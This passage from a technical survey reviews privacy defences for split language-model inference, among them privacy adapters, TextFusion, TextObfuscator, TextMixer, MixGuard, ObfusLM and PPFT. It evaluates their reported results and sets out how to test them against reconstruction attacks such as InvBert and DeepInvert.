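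Only the noise can support a formal guarantee, so CAPE depends on a correct noise formula. If it also copies DPNR's sensitivity of 1 for the whole vector, its stated ε is far too low for the same reason. Adversarial training can't correct this, because it doesn't bound what another attacker could learn. The next two sections include tests of CAPE (2021) against text reconstruction.

### Privacy adapters for chat models

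Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Sehatbakhsh (2026), in *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks*, bring adversarial training to split inference with models such as Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. Their adversary predicts the token at each position instead of an attribute of the writer. The client runs the embedding step and the first four layers, with a small trainable network, called a privacy adapter, after each layer:

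G(h) = LN(W₂ · σ(LN(W₁h)))

W₁ compresses the hidden state from 4,096 numbers to r numbers, where r is 256, 512 or 1,024 in the tests. W₂ expands it again. σ is a non-linear function, and LN rescales the numbers to a standard range. With r = 512, the four adapters have about 17 million parameters, or 0.25% of Llama 2 7B. The model's own layers stay unchanged.

The adapters are trained to minimise

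(1 − λ)Lₙ − λLₐ

where Lₙ is the model's error in predicting the next token and Lₐ is the adversary's error in identifying the tokens of the prompt. To compute Lₙ, the developers run the altered hidden states through all of the server's layers. They update the adversary three times for each update of the adapters. Here λ lies between 0 and 1, so its values aren't comparable with those in the 2018 papers.

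Adapters normally add a correction δ(h) to the hidden state, but these replace it. Noorbakhsh and colleagues prove that adding a correction removes no information if different hidden states always give different sums h + δ(h). This is guaranteed when the correction changes more slowly than the hidden state, which they argue is typical of such adapters. When they tested the additive version, the adversary used in training was reduced to recovering about 50% of tokens, but a fresh attacker recovered more than 85%. Elazar and Goldberg had found the same problem in a much smaller model.

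The replacement adapters did better. The table shows token recovery for Llama 2 7B with r = 256. The fresh attacker is the kind of classifier Luo and colleagues used, retrained on the adapters' output.

| Text | λ | Perplexity | Training adversary | Fresh attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline reviews | No adapters | 33.7 | 91.1% | 92.4% |
| Airline reviews | 0.5 | 90.1 | 50.8% | 63.4% |
| Airline reviews | 0.9 | 95.9 | 36.1% | 38.9% |
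| Medical | No adapters | 25.9 | 87.3% | 88.7% |
| Medical | 0.5 | 60.1 | 51.0% | 53.7% |
| Medical | 0.9 | 82.6 | 12.5% | 34.8% |
| Legal | No adapters | 7.8 | 95.5% | 96.7% |
| Legal | 0.5 | 11.9 | 51.2% | 53.8% |
| Legal | 0.9 | 30.9 | 32.0% | 34.5% |

Noorbakhsh and colleagues conclude that fresh attackers closely track the training adversary. This holds in most rows, but on medical text at λ = 0.9 the fresh attacker recovered nearly three times as many tokens as the training adversary. A third attack, which searches for embeddings that reproduce the hidden states, did worse than the fresh classifier in every row.

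This training reduces utility considerably. At λ = 0.5, perplexity on medical text more than doubled. The tests used passages of at most 32 tokens and didn't grade the model's answers, so it is unclear how useful a reply to Maria Keller would be.

A comparison with other defences somewhat overstates the adapters' protection because it lists the training adversary's recovery rates for them, although its caption specifies the fresh attacker. On airline reviews, the fresh attacker recovered 64.9% of tokens under Laplace noise at a perplexity of 75.2, so the adapters' 63.4% at a perplexity of 90.1 is not a clear improvement. The adapters do have an advantage on legal text, where the same noise left 85.8% of tokens recoverable at a higher perplexity than theirs.

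The adapters increased processing time by only 5.6% to 8.4% across the three models tested. With a Jetson Orin Nano (a small computer for embedded devices) as the client and an RTX 4090 as the server, Llama 2 7B took 54.1 milliseconds to process 64 tokens with the adapters and 49.9 milliseconds without them.

### Whether the sensitive words are safe

Noorbakhsh and colleagues also report that the adapters protect sensitive words more than common ones. They count 118 frequent words and punctuation marks as common and everything else as sensitive. As λ rose from 0.1 to 0.9, recovery of sensitive tokens in Llama 2 7B fell from 85–89% to 54–58%, while recovery of common tokens stayed at 88% or more. These figures don't fit the overall rates in the table above, since an overall rate can't be lower than the rates for both groups. They may come from a different test.

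The scoring also favours the defence. In one example, the attacker turned "patients with Gangrene" into "individuals with gangrene", and the analysis counted both "patients" and "Gangrene" as protected, even though the recovered "gangrene" differed only in its capital letter. Under this scoring, an attacker who recovered "Warfarin" from Maria Keller's question would count as having failed. Other examples show more protection. "SSRI", a type of antidepressant, became "TLRI", and a birth year and a city were lost completely.

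This protection must come from the training, because the adapter's narrow middle doesn't guarantee it. Identifying one of Llama 2's 32,000 tokens takes about 15 bits, and 256 numbers stored at 16 bits each can hold 4,096 bits. When Noorbakhsh and colleagues used principal components instead of the adapter to reduce the hidden states to 256 dimensions, a fresh attacker still recovered 83% to 95% of tokens.

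Their tests also leave out the position-by-position attack of Thomas and colleagues, which would probably be the most dangerous. They assume that the server knows the adapters' weights, and the adapters use no randomness, so the server could include the adapters in this attack. It would fail only where the adapters made different tokens almost indistinguishable.

### Mutual information

Noorbakhsh and colleagues designed the training to reduce mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For a prompt X and the representation Z that the server receives,

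I(X; Z) = H(X) − H(X | Z)

H(X) is the uncertainty about the prompt before seeing the representation Z, and H(X | Z) is the average uncertainty that remains after seeing it. Suppose a prompt names one of eight equally likely drugs, which is 3 bits of uncertainty. If the representation narrows the choice to two equally likely drugs, 1 bit remains and 2 bits have leaked.

A small enough value would protect against every attacker. If all prompts of n tokens from a vocabulary of size V are equally likely, a result called Fano's inequality gives

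Pr[exact recovery] ≤ (I(X; Z) + 1) / (n log₂ V)

For a prompt of 32 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, keeping the chance of exact recovery below 10% would require limiting the leak to about 47 bits. Real prompts are far from equally likely, so an attacker who knows how people write starts with an advantage that this formula does not include.

The harder problem is finding the value of I(X; Z), which nobody can compute directly for a large model. Researchers often estimate it with a second network, called a critic, that gives a score T to each pair of a prompt and a representation. For any critic,

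E[T(X, Z)] − log E[exp T(X, Z′)] ≤ I(X; Z)

where Z′ is a representation of an unrelated prompt. Training the critic makes the left side as large as possible. The result is a lower bound: a high value proves a leak, but a low value may only mean that the critic is poor.

*Separating Measurement Failures from Defence Failures in Split Language-Model Privacy* (Politis and Pappas, 2026) gives an extreme example in which the client sends one of 256 equally likely symbols without any protection, so Z = X and 8 bits leak. With a critic fixed at zero, the estimated leak is 0 − log 1 = 0, although the server can read everything. Adding a second estimate of the same kind doesn't help, because it also bounds the leak only from below.

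The theory behind the adapters has the same weakness. Noorbakhsh and colleagues give an upper bound that is supposed to hold for any adversary q:

I(X; Z) ≤ E[log q(X | Z)] − E[log q(X | Z′)]

An adversary that ignores the representation makes the right side zero, so the bound can't hold for every q. Their proof drops a nonnegative term, which gives a lower bound instead of an upper one. In an appendix, they acknowledge that training uses a lower bound for each position and doesn't directly limit the information in the whole prompt.

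They argue that the leaks about individual tokens add up to at least the leak about the whole prompt, but this isn't true in general either. Suppose two independent facts about a user are each equally likely to be true or false, and the representation shows only whether they match. The representation reveals 1 bit about the pair but nothing about either fact alone. A server that already knew one fact from a billing record could work out the other.

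Local differential privacy does provide an upper bound. If its guarantee covers the whole prompt, no output can be more than e^ε times as likely for one prompt as on average over all prompts. The mutual information is therefore at most ε in natural logarithms, or about 1.44ε bits. At ε = 1, the server learns at most about 1.44 bits on average, whatever adversary the developers used in training.

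## Fusing, mixing and clustering token representations

With the privacy adapters in the previous section, the client still sends one vector per token, in order, so an attacker can train on matched pairs of tokens and vectors. Representation fusion is meant to break this one-to-one link. The client can merge the vectors of several tokens, mix them with vectors from other texts, or move the vectors of similar words so close together that a little noise makes them hard to tell apart.

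Merging alone does not hide much, because an attacker can still recover token embeddings from their sum. Suppose the client adds the embeddings of "take" and "warfarin", each of length 1. Since token embeddings are nearly perpendicular, the sum's dot product with either embedding is about 1, while its dot product with almost any other word's embedding is close to 0. An attacker who knows that the vector is a sum can find both words by comparing it with the public embedding table. Practical methods therefore combine merging with extra training, noise or a secret key.

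### TextFusion: merging neighbouring tokens

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *TextFusion*, merge hidden states after the client's last layer. Their model is BERT, which puts a special marker at the start of every text and classifies the text from the marker's final hidden state. The client can therefore merge the other tokens without losing the position that carries the answer. It adds the hidden states of each adjacent pair, and a small network called the fusion predictor scores the sum:

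ĥᵢ = h₂ᵢ + h₂ᵢ₊₁

s(ĥᵢ) = σ(W₂ · tanh(W₁ĥᵢ + b₁) + b₂)

W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are learned, and σ keeps the score between 0 and 1. The client compares the score with a threshold to decide whether to merge the pair. If it merges them, it sends s(ĥᵢ) · ĥᵢ in place of the two original vectors. Multiplying by the score lets the predictor learn from the task's errors, but adds little privacy because it changes only the vector's length.

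Some tasks need a label for every token, such as marking which words are names. A merged vector can't receive two labels, so the client labels the easy tokens itself. Each local layer has a predictor that gives token i a probability pᵢ꜀ for each of C labels. The client measures the uncertainty as

sᵢ = −Σ꜀ pᵢ꜀ log pᵢ꜀ / log C

which is 0 for a certain label and 1 for a pure guess. If the uncertainty is below a threshold, the client records the label and may merge the token with confident neighbours. It sends the remaining tokens unmerged for the server to label. This means that an unusual surname, which a small local model may find hard to label, gets no protection from merging.

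A second measure, misleading training, is meant to protect both merged and unmerged vectors. For each vector, the developers find the closest vocabulary word that does not appear in the text. They then train the model so that a simple classifier would identify the vector as that word. Choosing a close word limits the loss of task performance.

Training has two stages:

1. Add the predictors to a BERT model already trained for the task, and train them together. For whole-text classification, merge every pair at this stage. For token labelling, merge none.
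2. Switch to merging by threshold and add the misleading loss. Vary the threshold so that the model copes with different amounts of merging.

### Results with BERT split after layer 3

Zhou and colleagues ran three of BERT's 12 layers on the client. The table shows their results for judging film reviews and for finding names in news text. InvBert predicts the word behind each vector. The whole-text attack uses all the vectors together to predict which words occur anywhere in the text, without matching vectors to words. Both columns give the share of distinct original words recovered.

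| Defence | Reviews: accuracy | InvBert | Whole-text attack | Names: F1 | InvBert | Whole-text attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.20% | 100% | 54.64% | 91.42 | 100% | 44.46% |
| DPNR | 89.56% | 94.66% | 53.79% | 82.80 | 78.66% | 23.52% |
| CAPE (2021) | 87.84% | 12.31% | 19.01% | 81.08 | 36.16% | 28.54% |
| SanText+ | 82.99% | 72.33% | 49.41% | 63.48 | 76.04% | 59.72% |
| TextFusion | 90.36% | 2.58% | 20.23% | 89.78 | 2.05% | 6.07% |

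TextFusion lost less than two points on either task and appears to block InvBert almost completely. With only one layer on the client, accuracy on reviews was still 89.22%, and InvBert recovered 2.45% of words.

But the InvBert comparison was unequal. Zhou and colleagues trained InvBert on each of the other vector-altering defences' own output. For TextFusion, they used an InvBert trained on the undefended model, arguing that an attacker could not get matched pairs of words and merged vectors. The whole-text attack, which needs no such pairs, recovered 20.23% of words from TextFusion on film reviews, nearly eight times InvBert's share and slightly more than the same attack recovered from CAPE (2021).

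Their ablation on the same reviews shows how much the choice of attacker matters.

| Training | Accuracy | Nearest neighbour | InvBert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.20% | 80.94% | 100% |
| Misleading training only | 92.02% | 0% | 100% |
| Merging only | 91.97% | 39.29% | 19.02% |
| Both | 90.36% | 0% | 2.58% |

Misleading training alone stopped the nearest-neighbour attack but had no effect on an InvBert trained on the misled vectors. This defence moves each word's vector to a new position, and an attacker with examples can learn the new positions. Zhou and colleagues also describe using this InvBert against the full system, but they report the same 2.58% as in the main test, so it is unclear which attacker produced the figure.

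### An attacker who knows about the merging

Because the provider trains the fusion predictor, the provider can work out which tokens the client would merge. In the later *TextMixer* paper, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) acknowledge this and build an adaptive attack on TextFusion. For whole-text classification, they train InvBert to recover one of the original words from each merged vector. For token labelling, they train it only on the unmerged tokens.

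The attack's first guess was right 49% of the time on both film reviews and news topics, and 21% to 22% on two name-finding tasks. With five guesses, it succeeded 92% of the time on reviews and 88% on news. The whole-text attack recovered 54% to 74% of words across the four tasks.

These tests applied the defence directly to token embeddings, before any transformer layer. This probably makes the attack easier than it would be after layer 3, so the results can't simply replace the 2.58%. But they show that an attacker can still collect useful training data despite merging. The weaker InvBert was used on the assumption that merging would prevent this.

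Whether or not merging protects the text, it reduces data transfer and processing time because the server receives fewer vectors. For a 128-token input, TextFusion cut the data sent from 384 KB to 192 KB and the processing time from 0.077 to 0.047 seconds.

### TextObfuscator: similar words share a centre

*TextObfuscator* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) keeps one vector per token but clusters the vectors of similar words. It assigns each word to a shared centre, called a prototype, and trains the client's layers to move the word's hidden state towards it. The client then adds random noise before sending the result. Because the words around a prototype are close together, modest noise can make one look like another.

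The method takes four steps:

1. Choose the prototypes. For token labelling, use the average hidden state of all words with the same label. For whole-text classification, group the vocabulary into 100 clusters of similar words and use their centres.
2. Separate words that matter to the task. "Good" and "bad" appear in similar contexts and may fall into the same cluster, which would make a review's opinion unreadable. The developers identify words typical of each class and move those from different classes into different clusters.
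3. Train the client's and server's layers together, with added noise.
4. In use, run the text through the client's layers, add fresh Laplace noise and send the vectors.

With hᵢ for the hidden state of word xᵢ and p(xᵢ) for its prototype, training minimises

L = Lₜ + ½γ₁ Σᵢ ‖hᵢ − p(xᵢ)‖² − γ₂D

Lₜ is the task's error and D is the average squared distance between prototypes, so the last term keeps the clusters apart. The published formula adds this term instead of subtracting it, which is presumably a misprint because adding it would pull the prototypes together.

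The table compares TextObfuscator with CAPE (2021) on RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, with three of its 12 layers on the client. The developers trained an InvBert-style attack against each defence, and the attack columns show how often the attack's first guess was right.

| Task | Undefended score | CAPE (2021) score | Attack | TextObfuscator score | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 94.38 | 89.44 | 5.06% | 91.51 | 5.48% |
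| News topics | 94.71 | 93.99 | 3.39% | 94.52 | 3.38% |
| Names, CoNLL2003 | 91.72 | 84.47 | 10.39% | 89.11 | 6.18% |
| Names, OntoNotes | 89.68 | 85.89 | 14.57% | 87.17 | 7.97% |

TextObfuscator's advantage was clearest in finding names in text, where it improved both privacy and accuracy. This task only requires recognising that a word is a person's name, so mixing up "John" and "Mike" does little harm.

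Both parts of the method, clustering and noise, are necessary. On film reviews, the attack recovered every word with clustering alone, 31% of words with noise alone, and 6% with both.

These experiments also weaken the earlier comparison with TextFusion. In them, DPNR let the attack recover only 4.39% of words from the same film reviews, at a task accuracy of 87.84%, compared with 94.66% of words at 89.56% in the TextFusion paper. The two papers used different models and also chose settings differently. The TextFusion paper kept the most accurate version of each competing method, while the TextObfuscator paper gave priority to privacy. DPNR's very poor result in the TextFusion paper therefore probably reflects weak noise.

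In a classifier of drug combinations, "warfarin" and "ibuprofen" might share a prototype because both are medicines. That would protect Maria Keller's prescription but hide the difference the classifier needs to answer her correctly. Giving the two words separate prototypes would preserve that difference but expose the prescription. TextObfuscator's developers also acknowledge that it has no formal privacy guarantee. The section on testing covers later attacks on it.

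### TextMixer: hiding one text among several

TextMixer combines the user's text with other texts, and the server processes them all at once. The idea comes from k-anonymity, a privacy rule under which each person's record must look the same as at least k − 1 others. The protocol has five steps:

1. The client chooses k − 1 synthetic texts, shuffles them with the real one, and adds Laplace noise to one text chosen at random.
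2. At each position, it combines the k token embeddings into one vector.
3. It shuffles the positions and sends the mixed vectors.
4. The server runs a model trained to process several mixed inputs, and returns mixed output vectors.
5. The client restores the positions, separates the outputs with another small network, and keeps the prediction for the real text.

The mixing formula is

x = (1/k) Σⱼ xⱼ ⊙ eⱼ

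where xⱼ is the token embedding from the j-th text and ⊙ multiplies two vectors number by number. Each place in the order has its own fixed random vector eⱼ, which lets the model tell the inputs apart. The client must keep the order secret, because these vectors are the same for everyone.

Zhou and colleagues applied the method to token embeddings with a BERT-based model. They mixed five or ten texts, depending on the task.

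| Task | Undefended score | TextMixer score | InvBert, first guess | InvBert, five guesses | Whole-text attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 94.10 | 90.93 | 12.17% | 36.07% | 21.11% |
| News topics | 94.92 | 92.23 | 2.22% | 5.62% | 16.09% |
| Names, CoNLL2003 | 90.47 | 86.24 | 4.14% | 11.26% | 18.45% |
| Names, OntoNotes | 87.07 | 82.38 | 11.45% | 31.12% | 20.95% |

The secret order provides most of the protection. On news topics, InvBert's first guess was right 89% of the time when the order was fixed and 2% of the time when it was random. Shuffling the positions mainly makes any recovered text harder to read, and a separate attack put about half the positions back in order.

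The choice of synthetic texts matters just as much. Real sentences from the training data worked best. When the developers built the synthetic texts from words with similar embeddings instead, InvBert recovered 88% of words on news topics and 60% on the CoNLL2003 name task, probably because such sequences don't resemble real writing. For the same reason, film reviews would hide Maria Keller's question poorly.

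According to the paper's privacy analysis, an attacker has at most a 1/k chance of identifying the real input, but this holds only if all k texts look equally likely to be the real one. A provider that holds the training data might recognise the synthetic sentences and remove their contribution from the mixture, an attack the published tests don't include.

Mixing adds little inference time. With five texts of 128 tokens, inference took 0.079 seconds, compared with 0.077 without protection, and the client sent the same amount of data. However, the server needs a model trained for mixed inputs.

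### Why generation is harder than classification

TextFusion, TextObfuscator and TextMixer were all built for classification, which needs little of the original text. A classifier can label a film review correctly even if the server can't distinguish "wonderful" from "superb". A model writing an answer may need an exact name, number or word order, and merging and clustering remove these details.

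Generation also repeats the computation for every new token. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *ObfusLM* that a poorly designed disguise can do more damage with each repetition, and that hiding only the prompt leaves the answer readable.

Mixing several texts adds a further difficulty. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Mixology*, explain that each prediction depends on the hidden states of earlier words, so the content of one text can contaminate the predictions for another. Their method, MixGuard, tries to cancel the other texts afterwards. It protects data used for fine-tuning in a three-part split:

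1. The client inserts secret random tokens into the private text, and runs it through the first layers along with several other texts.
2. It uses secret matrices A and B to combine their hidden states into m mixed messages.
3. The server runs each message through its layers and returns the results.
4. The client reverses B, then adds and subtracts the results so that the other texts cancel.
5. A small calibration network corrects the remaining error before the last layers run.

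The cancellation depends on secret signs vᵢ, each +1 or −1, and on choosing A so that

Σᵢ vᵢaᵢⱼ = 1 for the private text, and 0 for every other text j

This would recover the private result exactly if the server's layers were linear, but they aren't, so the client needs the calibration network. On a set of maths problems, Qwen3-1.7B fine-tuned with MixGuard answered 45.5% correctly, compared with 46.9% after ordinary fine-tuning and 35.0% without calibration. An attack on the transmitted hidden states produced text with a ROUGE-L overlap of 0.042 with the original (1 would be a perfect copy), compared with 0.760 without protection.

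The linear mixing may have a weakness, however. Because the client can cancel the other texts, some combination of the m messages equals the private text's clean hidden states. A server that knew the client's layers could run candidate tokens through them and check whether each resulting state was a combination of the received vectors. With thousands of dimensions and only a few messages, wrong tokens would rarely pass. A match would reveal the weights of the combination, which the server could use to recover the hidden states of the whole text. Fine-tuning changes the client's layers, so the server might have only an approximate copy, which would make this test less reliable.

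### ObfusLM: a private vocabulary

ObfusLM protects both prompt and answer by giving each client its own secret version of the model's vocabulary. The client needs a copy of the embedding matrix and, for generation, of the output matrix that turns hidden states into token scores:

1. Shuffle the rows of both matrices with a secret permutation, so that token number 500 might become number 17,302.
2. Group tokens with similar embeddings into clusters of about k.
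3. Replace each embedding with a weighted mixture of the embeddings in its cluster, using randomised weights. Apply the same mixing to the output matrix.
4. Send both altered matrices to the server, which fine-tunes the model on the client's data in the new numbering.
5. Send prompts as the new token numbers. The server replies in the same numbering, which only the client can convert back into words.

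Step 3 is needed because permutation alone gives limited protection. *DeepInvert* (2026) notes that an attacker can often identify shuffled embeddings by matching them to a public embedding table.

Lin and colleagues use a guarantee called (k, ε)-anonymity. For each embedding e, there must be a set of at least k embeddings e′ such that, for every set of outputs O,

Pr[P(e) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[P(e′) ∈ O]

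where P is the randomised transformation. As with CusText's short lists, the guarantee covers only tokens in the same group. It leaves out tokens whose embeddings are unlike any others. The stated ε also appears too low, because the proof bases the noise on the range of a single weight, although each token's mixture uses a whole set of weights. DPNR has a similar error.

The table's first two rows show accuracy with BERT, and the last two show word overlap between Llama 3 8B's answers and reference answers. ObfusLM+ is a stronger version that also disguises the dimensions of the hidden states throughout the model. The attack columns show the share of tokens recovered.

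| Task | Undefended | ObfusLM | Nearest neighbour | InvBert | ObfusLM+ | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 92.02 | 89.11 | 19.98% | 28.14% | not given | not given |
| Matching questions to passages | 90.70 | 87.50 | 20.83% | 24.08% | not given | not given |
| Alpaca instructions | 75.48 | 70.93 | 15.42% | not given | 66.08 | 0% |
| Databricks instructions | 70.31 | 57.18 | 23.82% | not given | 49.00 | 0% |

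The loss was much larger on the Databricks instructions, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the longer texts in that dataset. A nearest-neighbour score of zero is also weak evidence that ObfusLM+ protects the input, since OSNIP and misleading training also scored zero against the same kind of attack but were still vulnerable to others.

Because "warfarin" gets the same numbers in every prompt, the server can use word frequencies to work out which numbers stand for which word, as it can with DP3's table of replacements. In one test, an attacker who had seen half of the private Alpaca texts recovered 10.5% of tokens this way. A nearest-neighbour attack scored 24.7 out of 100 for text overlap, and adding a language model that looked for plausible sentences raised the score to about 29. The section on testing covers later attacks.

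ObfusLM also requires some setup. For Llama 3 8B, the two matrices together take up about 2.1 GB at 16-bit precision. The vendor must then fine-tune and store altered model parts for each client, because the model performs much worse without this fine-tuning.

### Pooling tokens for a text-free prompt

Yoon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model*, take a simpler approach to generation. In their system, PPFT, the client runs a separate encoder called ModernBERT-large and averages its output vectors in groups of k:

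uⱼ = (1/k) Σ hᵢ, summed over the k tokens in group j

With k = 4, a 100-token prompt becomes 25 vectors, one for each group of four tokens. For other prompt lengths, the last group may be shorter. The client adds noise using the metric differential privacy method, scales each vector to length 1 and sends the results to the server. There, a small network converts the vectors into the input format of a Llama model, which writes the answer.

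Training takes two stages. First, the developers train the encoder, the conversion network and Llama together to answer general questions from pooled vectors without noise. Then they keep the encoder fixed and train the server's part on medical and legal questions, using noisy vectors. The server receives the correct answers as plain text in this stage, so those answers are not private.

The table shows accuracy with k = 4 and ε = 75. The scores without noise still use pooled vectors, so the comparison measures the accuracy lost to noise but not the accuracy lost by replacing text with vectors.

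| Questions | Llama 8B, no noise | Llama 8B, noise | Llama 1B, no noise | Llama 1B, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, Pri-DDX | 92.8% | 59.2% | 70.7% | 45.4% |
| Medical, Pri-NLICE | 90.5% | 69.8% | 66.2% | 48.7% |
| Legal, Pri-SLJA | 94.7% | 90.5% | 90.0% | 76.9% |

The 8B model kept most of its accuracy on legal questions but lost 34 points on one medical dataset. It still outperformed PrivacyRestore, a competing method, on all three datasets, with the smallest margin, 1.3 points, on Pri-DDX.

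Larger groups improve privacy but preserve less useful information. The next table gives accuracy and reconstruction at ε = 75. The ordinary attacker trained on vectors without noise, while the adaptive attacker trained on noisy ones.

| Tokens per group | Accuracy, legal | ROUGE-L, ordinary attacker, legal | ROUGE-L, adaptive attacker, medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90.5% | 0.405 | 0.440 |
| 8 | 83.6% | 0.355 | 0.338 |
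| 16 | 76.3% | 0.324 | 0.180 |

The two attack columns can't be compared directly because they use different questions. On the medical set, the ordinary attacker stayed below 0.25 with groups of four, so training on noisy vectors helped considerably. A third attacker, which started from the Llama model the provider had already trained to read these vectors, reached 0.393.

ROUGE-L is hard to interpret here because the synthetic medical prompts all follow the same template, so an attacker can score well by reproducing the template with the wrong patient details. The ordinary attacker recovered fewer than 1% of ages and about 10% of symptoms, but Yoon and colleagues don't give these figures for the stronger attackers. In one of their examples, the provider-based attacker recovered that the patient was a 57-year-old man with muscle spasms in the neck, and turned "involuntary eye movement" into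 "eye jumping". That would be a serious leak for the patient, even though most of the wording is wrong.

PPFT's formal guarantee allows much more leakage than its stated privacy budget of 150 suggests. Yoon and colleagues gave every method this budget, but it covered the whole prompt for word-by-word noise and each transmitted vector separately for PPFT. Changing one word can alter all of PPFT's vectors because the encoder uses context. A 106-token medical prompt produces 27 vectors, so its worst-case total is 4,050. The case for PPFT's privacy therefore depends on the attack results.

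Only part of the exchange is "text-free". In the tests, the client disguised the question but left the list of possible answers unchanged, so the server could infer what kind of illness the user was asking about. As in any two-part split, the server can also read the answer it writes.

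## Testing a defence against text reconstruction

TextObfuscator's developers reported that an InvBert-style attack recovered about 5% of words from film reviews. In *DeepInvert*, published in August 2026, a different team ran InvBert against TextObfuscator on the same reviews and recovered 79% of tokens. Both teams used RoBERTa and kept task accuracy at about 91%, but their noise settings may have differed, and the later team based its InvBert on a complete language model. A recovery rate applies only to the attack and set-up tested, and a weak attack can make almost any defence look safe.

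A sound test has six steps:

1. Write down everything the server sees and knows.
2. Confirm that the attack succeeds on undefended input.
3. Measure how well an attacker does by guessing blindly.
4. Train the attack on simulated output of the defence.
5. Let a language model repair the reconstruction.
6. Measure utility at the same privacy setting.

### What the server sees and knows

For each test, Politis and Pappas record the model and the layer where the client cuts it, the messages the attacker sees, the weights the attacker holds, the compute available to the attacker, the type of text, and the measure of success. Changing any of these can change the result.

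A privacy test can miss a leak if it doesn't cover every message the client sends. *Privacy Failure in Split-LLM Training, The Returned Gradient Nullifies the Decoys* (Politis and Pappas, 2026) describes a training system that sent vectors to the server in batches of 80, of which 32 were real and 48 were decoys. The system passed a privacy test that attacked only these vectors. But the client also sent gradients to the server. The decoys didn't count towards the training loss, so their gradients were exactly zero, and the server could pick out the real vectors in all 4,096 batches examined in each of nine runs. This did not reveal the words, but it made the decoys useless. Clipping the gradients and adding noise hid the pattern and did little harm to the model.

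Ordinary inference involves no gradients, so this leak affects only training. During inference, a tester is more likely to overlook leaks from the answer text, the number of vectors, repeated versions of the same prompt, or the hidden states the server computes in its own layers.

### Confirming that the attack works

The undefended input should come from the same part of the same model as the defended input. On the training system's undefended vectors, one attack identified up to 28.5% of tokens, compared with 4.4% for guessing. On defended vectors it identified at most 5.6%, compared with 5.3% for guessing. But the same attack did little better than guessing on undefended vectors from a different representation, so its failure on defended vectors from that representation would not have shown that the defence worked. Even 28.5% is modest, since other attacks recover more than 90% of tokens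 from undefended hidden states.

Testers can also plant a leak of known size and check that they detect it. When Politis and Pappas planted one in 4% of the data, token recovery was 0.35 percentage points above guessing, below their one-point limit, so a test like this could miss a defence that exposes one token in 25. With a leak in 10% of the data, recovery was 4.2 points above guessing.

### Measuring blind guessing

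The simplest blind guess is to name the most common token every time. In Politis and Pappas's tests, this guess was right for 2.6% of tokens in Wikipedia text, 6.3% in synthetic clinical notes and 20.3% in source code. A recovery rate of 20% would therefore be a serious leak for Wikipedia text but no better than this blind guess for code.

The attack suite subtracts the guessing rate from the upper confidence limit of each attack's recovery rate. A defence passes only if the largest difference is at most one percentage point. The rule also requires at least three runs and an attack that succeeds on undefended input. A defence that leaks nothing will still fail if the test is too small. If guessing and the attack both score 5%, the upper limit after 1,000 tokens is about 2 points above the guessing rate. It takes about 4,000 tokens to bring the difference below 1 point.

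Another useful control is to train the attack on vectors paired with the wrong tokens. If the attack still beats guessing, the test is faulty. For measures of word overlap, the baseline should be the score of an unrelated prompt, which was almost 21% in the SpliTEE tests.

### InvBert and shadow models

Kugler, Münker and colleagues (2021), in *InvBERT*, wanted to know whether libraries could publish BERT's hidden states for copyrighted books without giving away the text. Their attack has four steps:

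1. Collect text similar to the target.
2. Run it through the encoder and record the vector for each token.
3. Train a classifier to name the token from its vector.
4. Apply the classifier to the target's vectors.

A second version works without the tokeniser. It reads all the vectors of a sentence and writes out the text from beginning to end. The table shows the share of sentences that each version recovered without error after training on fan fiction.

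| Training samples | With tokeniser, fan fiction | Without tokeniser, fan fiction | With tokeniser, older literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 million | 99.3% | 91.7% | 86.9% |
| 591,000 | 97.7% | 80.5% | 78.4% |
| 59,000 | 79.0% | 40.1% | 44.3% |
| 5,900 | 21.8% | 2.5% | 9.5% |

InvBert works so well here because the attacker can produce exact pairs of tokens and vectors. If the defence uses random numbers or a secret key, the attacker has to simulate it with a shadow model, which is their own copy of the defence with its own random numbers and keys. The attacker runs this copy on text they already have, called shadow data.

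For simple noise, the simulation can be nearly perfect, because the attacker can draw from the same distribution as the client. It is less accurate for ObfusLM, because the client uses the same secret numbering and mixing of tokens for every prompt, and these differ from the ones in the attacker's copy. InvBert then learns details specific to the shadow model. In *DeepInvert*, InvBert's accuracy on the real vectors fell as training continued.

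Simulating the defence in the attack also matters when the defence has no secret. Politis and Pappas tested a defence that compressed GPT-2's hidden states from 768 numbers to between 64 and 256. An attack that included the compression step in its search still recovered an average of 19% to 69% of tokens, depending on the layer.

### How DeepInvert uses unlabelled vectors

The server also has the vectors that clients send. These aren't labelled with the tokens they stand for, but they come from the real defence. DeepInvert trains on them as well as on labelled vectors from shadow models.

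The supervised part resembles InvBert. Write f(z)ᵢ(v) for the probability that the attack model gives to token v at position i when it reads the vectors z. For a shadow text with known tokens x₁, …, xₙ, training minimises

Lₛ = −(1/n) Σᵢ log f(z)ᵢ(xᵢ)

The unlabelled part is consistency training. It uses two versions of the attack model, a teacher and a student:

1. Make two copies of the vectors for a received text. Replace about 20% of the vectors in one copy, and 40% in the other, with a placeholder.
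2. Have the teacher predict the tokens from the lightly masked copy.
3. Train the student to make similar predictions from the heavily masked copy.

The loss is

Lᵤ = (1/n) Σᵢ D(fₛ(z strong)ᵢ ‖ fₜ(z weak)ᵢ)

where fₛ is the student, fₜ is the teacher, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence over the teacher's 500 most likely tokens. The student has to use the surrounding vectors to fill the gaps, so it learns which words tend to occur together in the clients' own text. Comparing 500 tokens helps because, early in training, the correct token is often among the likely candidates but not in first place.

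The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's. After each step, each teacher weight becomes 99.8% of its old value plus 0.2% of the student's. This prevents sudden changes in the student from destabilising training. Supervised steps make up 70% of the first round of training and 30% of the last.

Against ObfusLM, the attacker also trains on seven shadow models with different secrets, so the attack model has to rely on patterns they all share. Each additional shadow model helped less than the one before, and masking mattered more than adding shadow models. With seven shadow models and standard consistency training, the attack recovered 37.7% of tokens. Masking raised this to 70.2%, and using 500 candidates instead of a single guess raised it to 73.5%.

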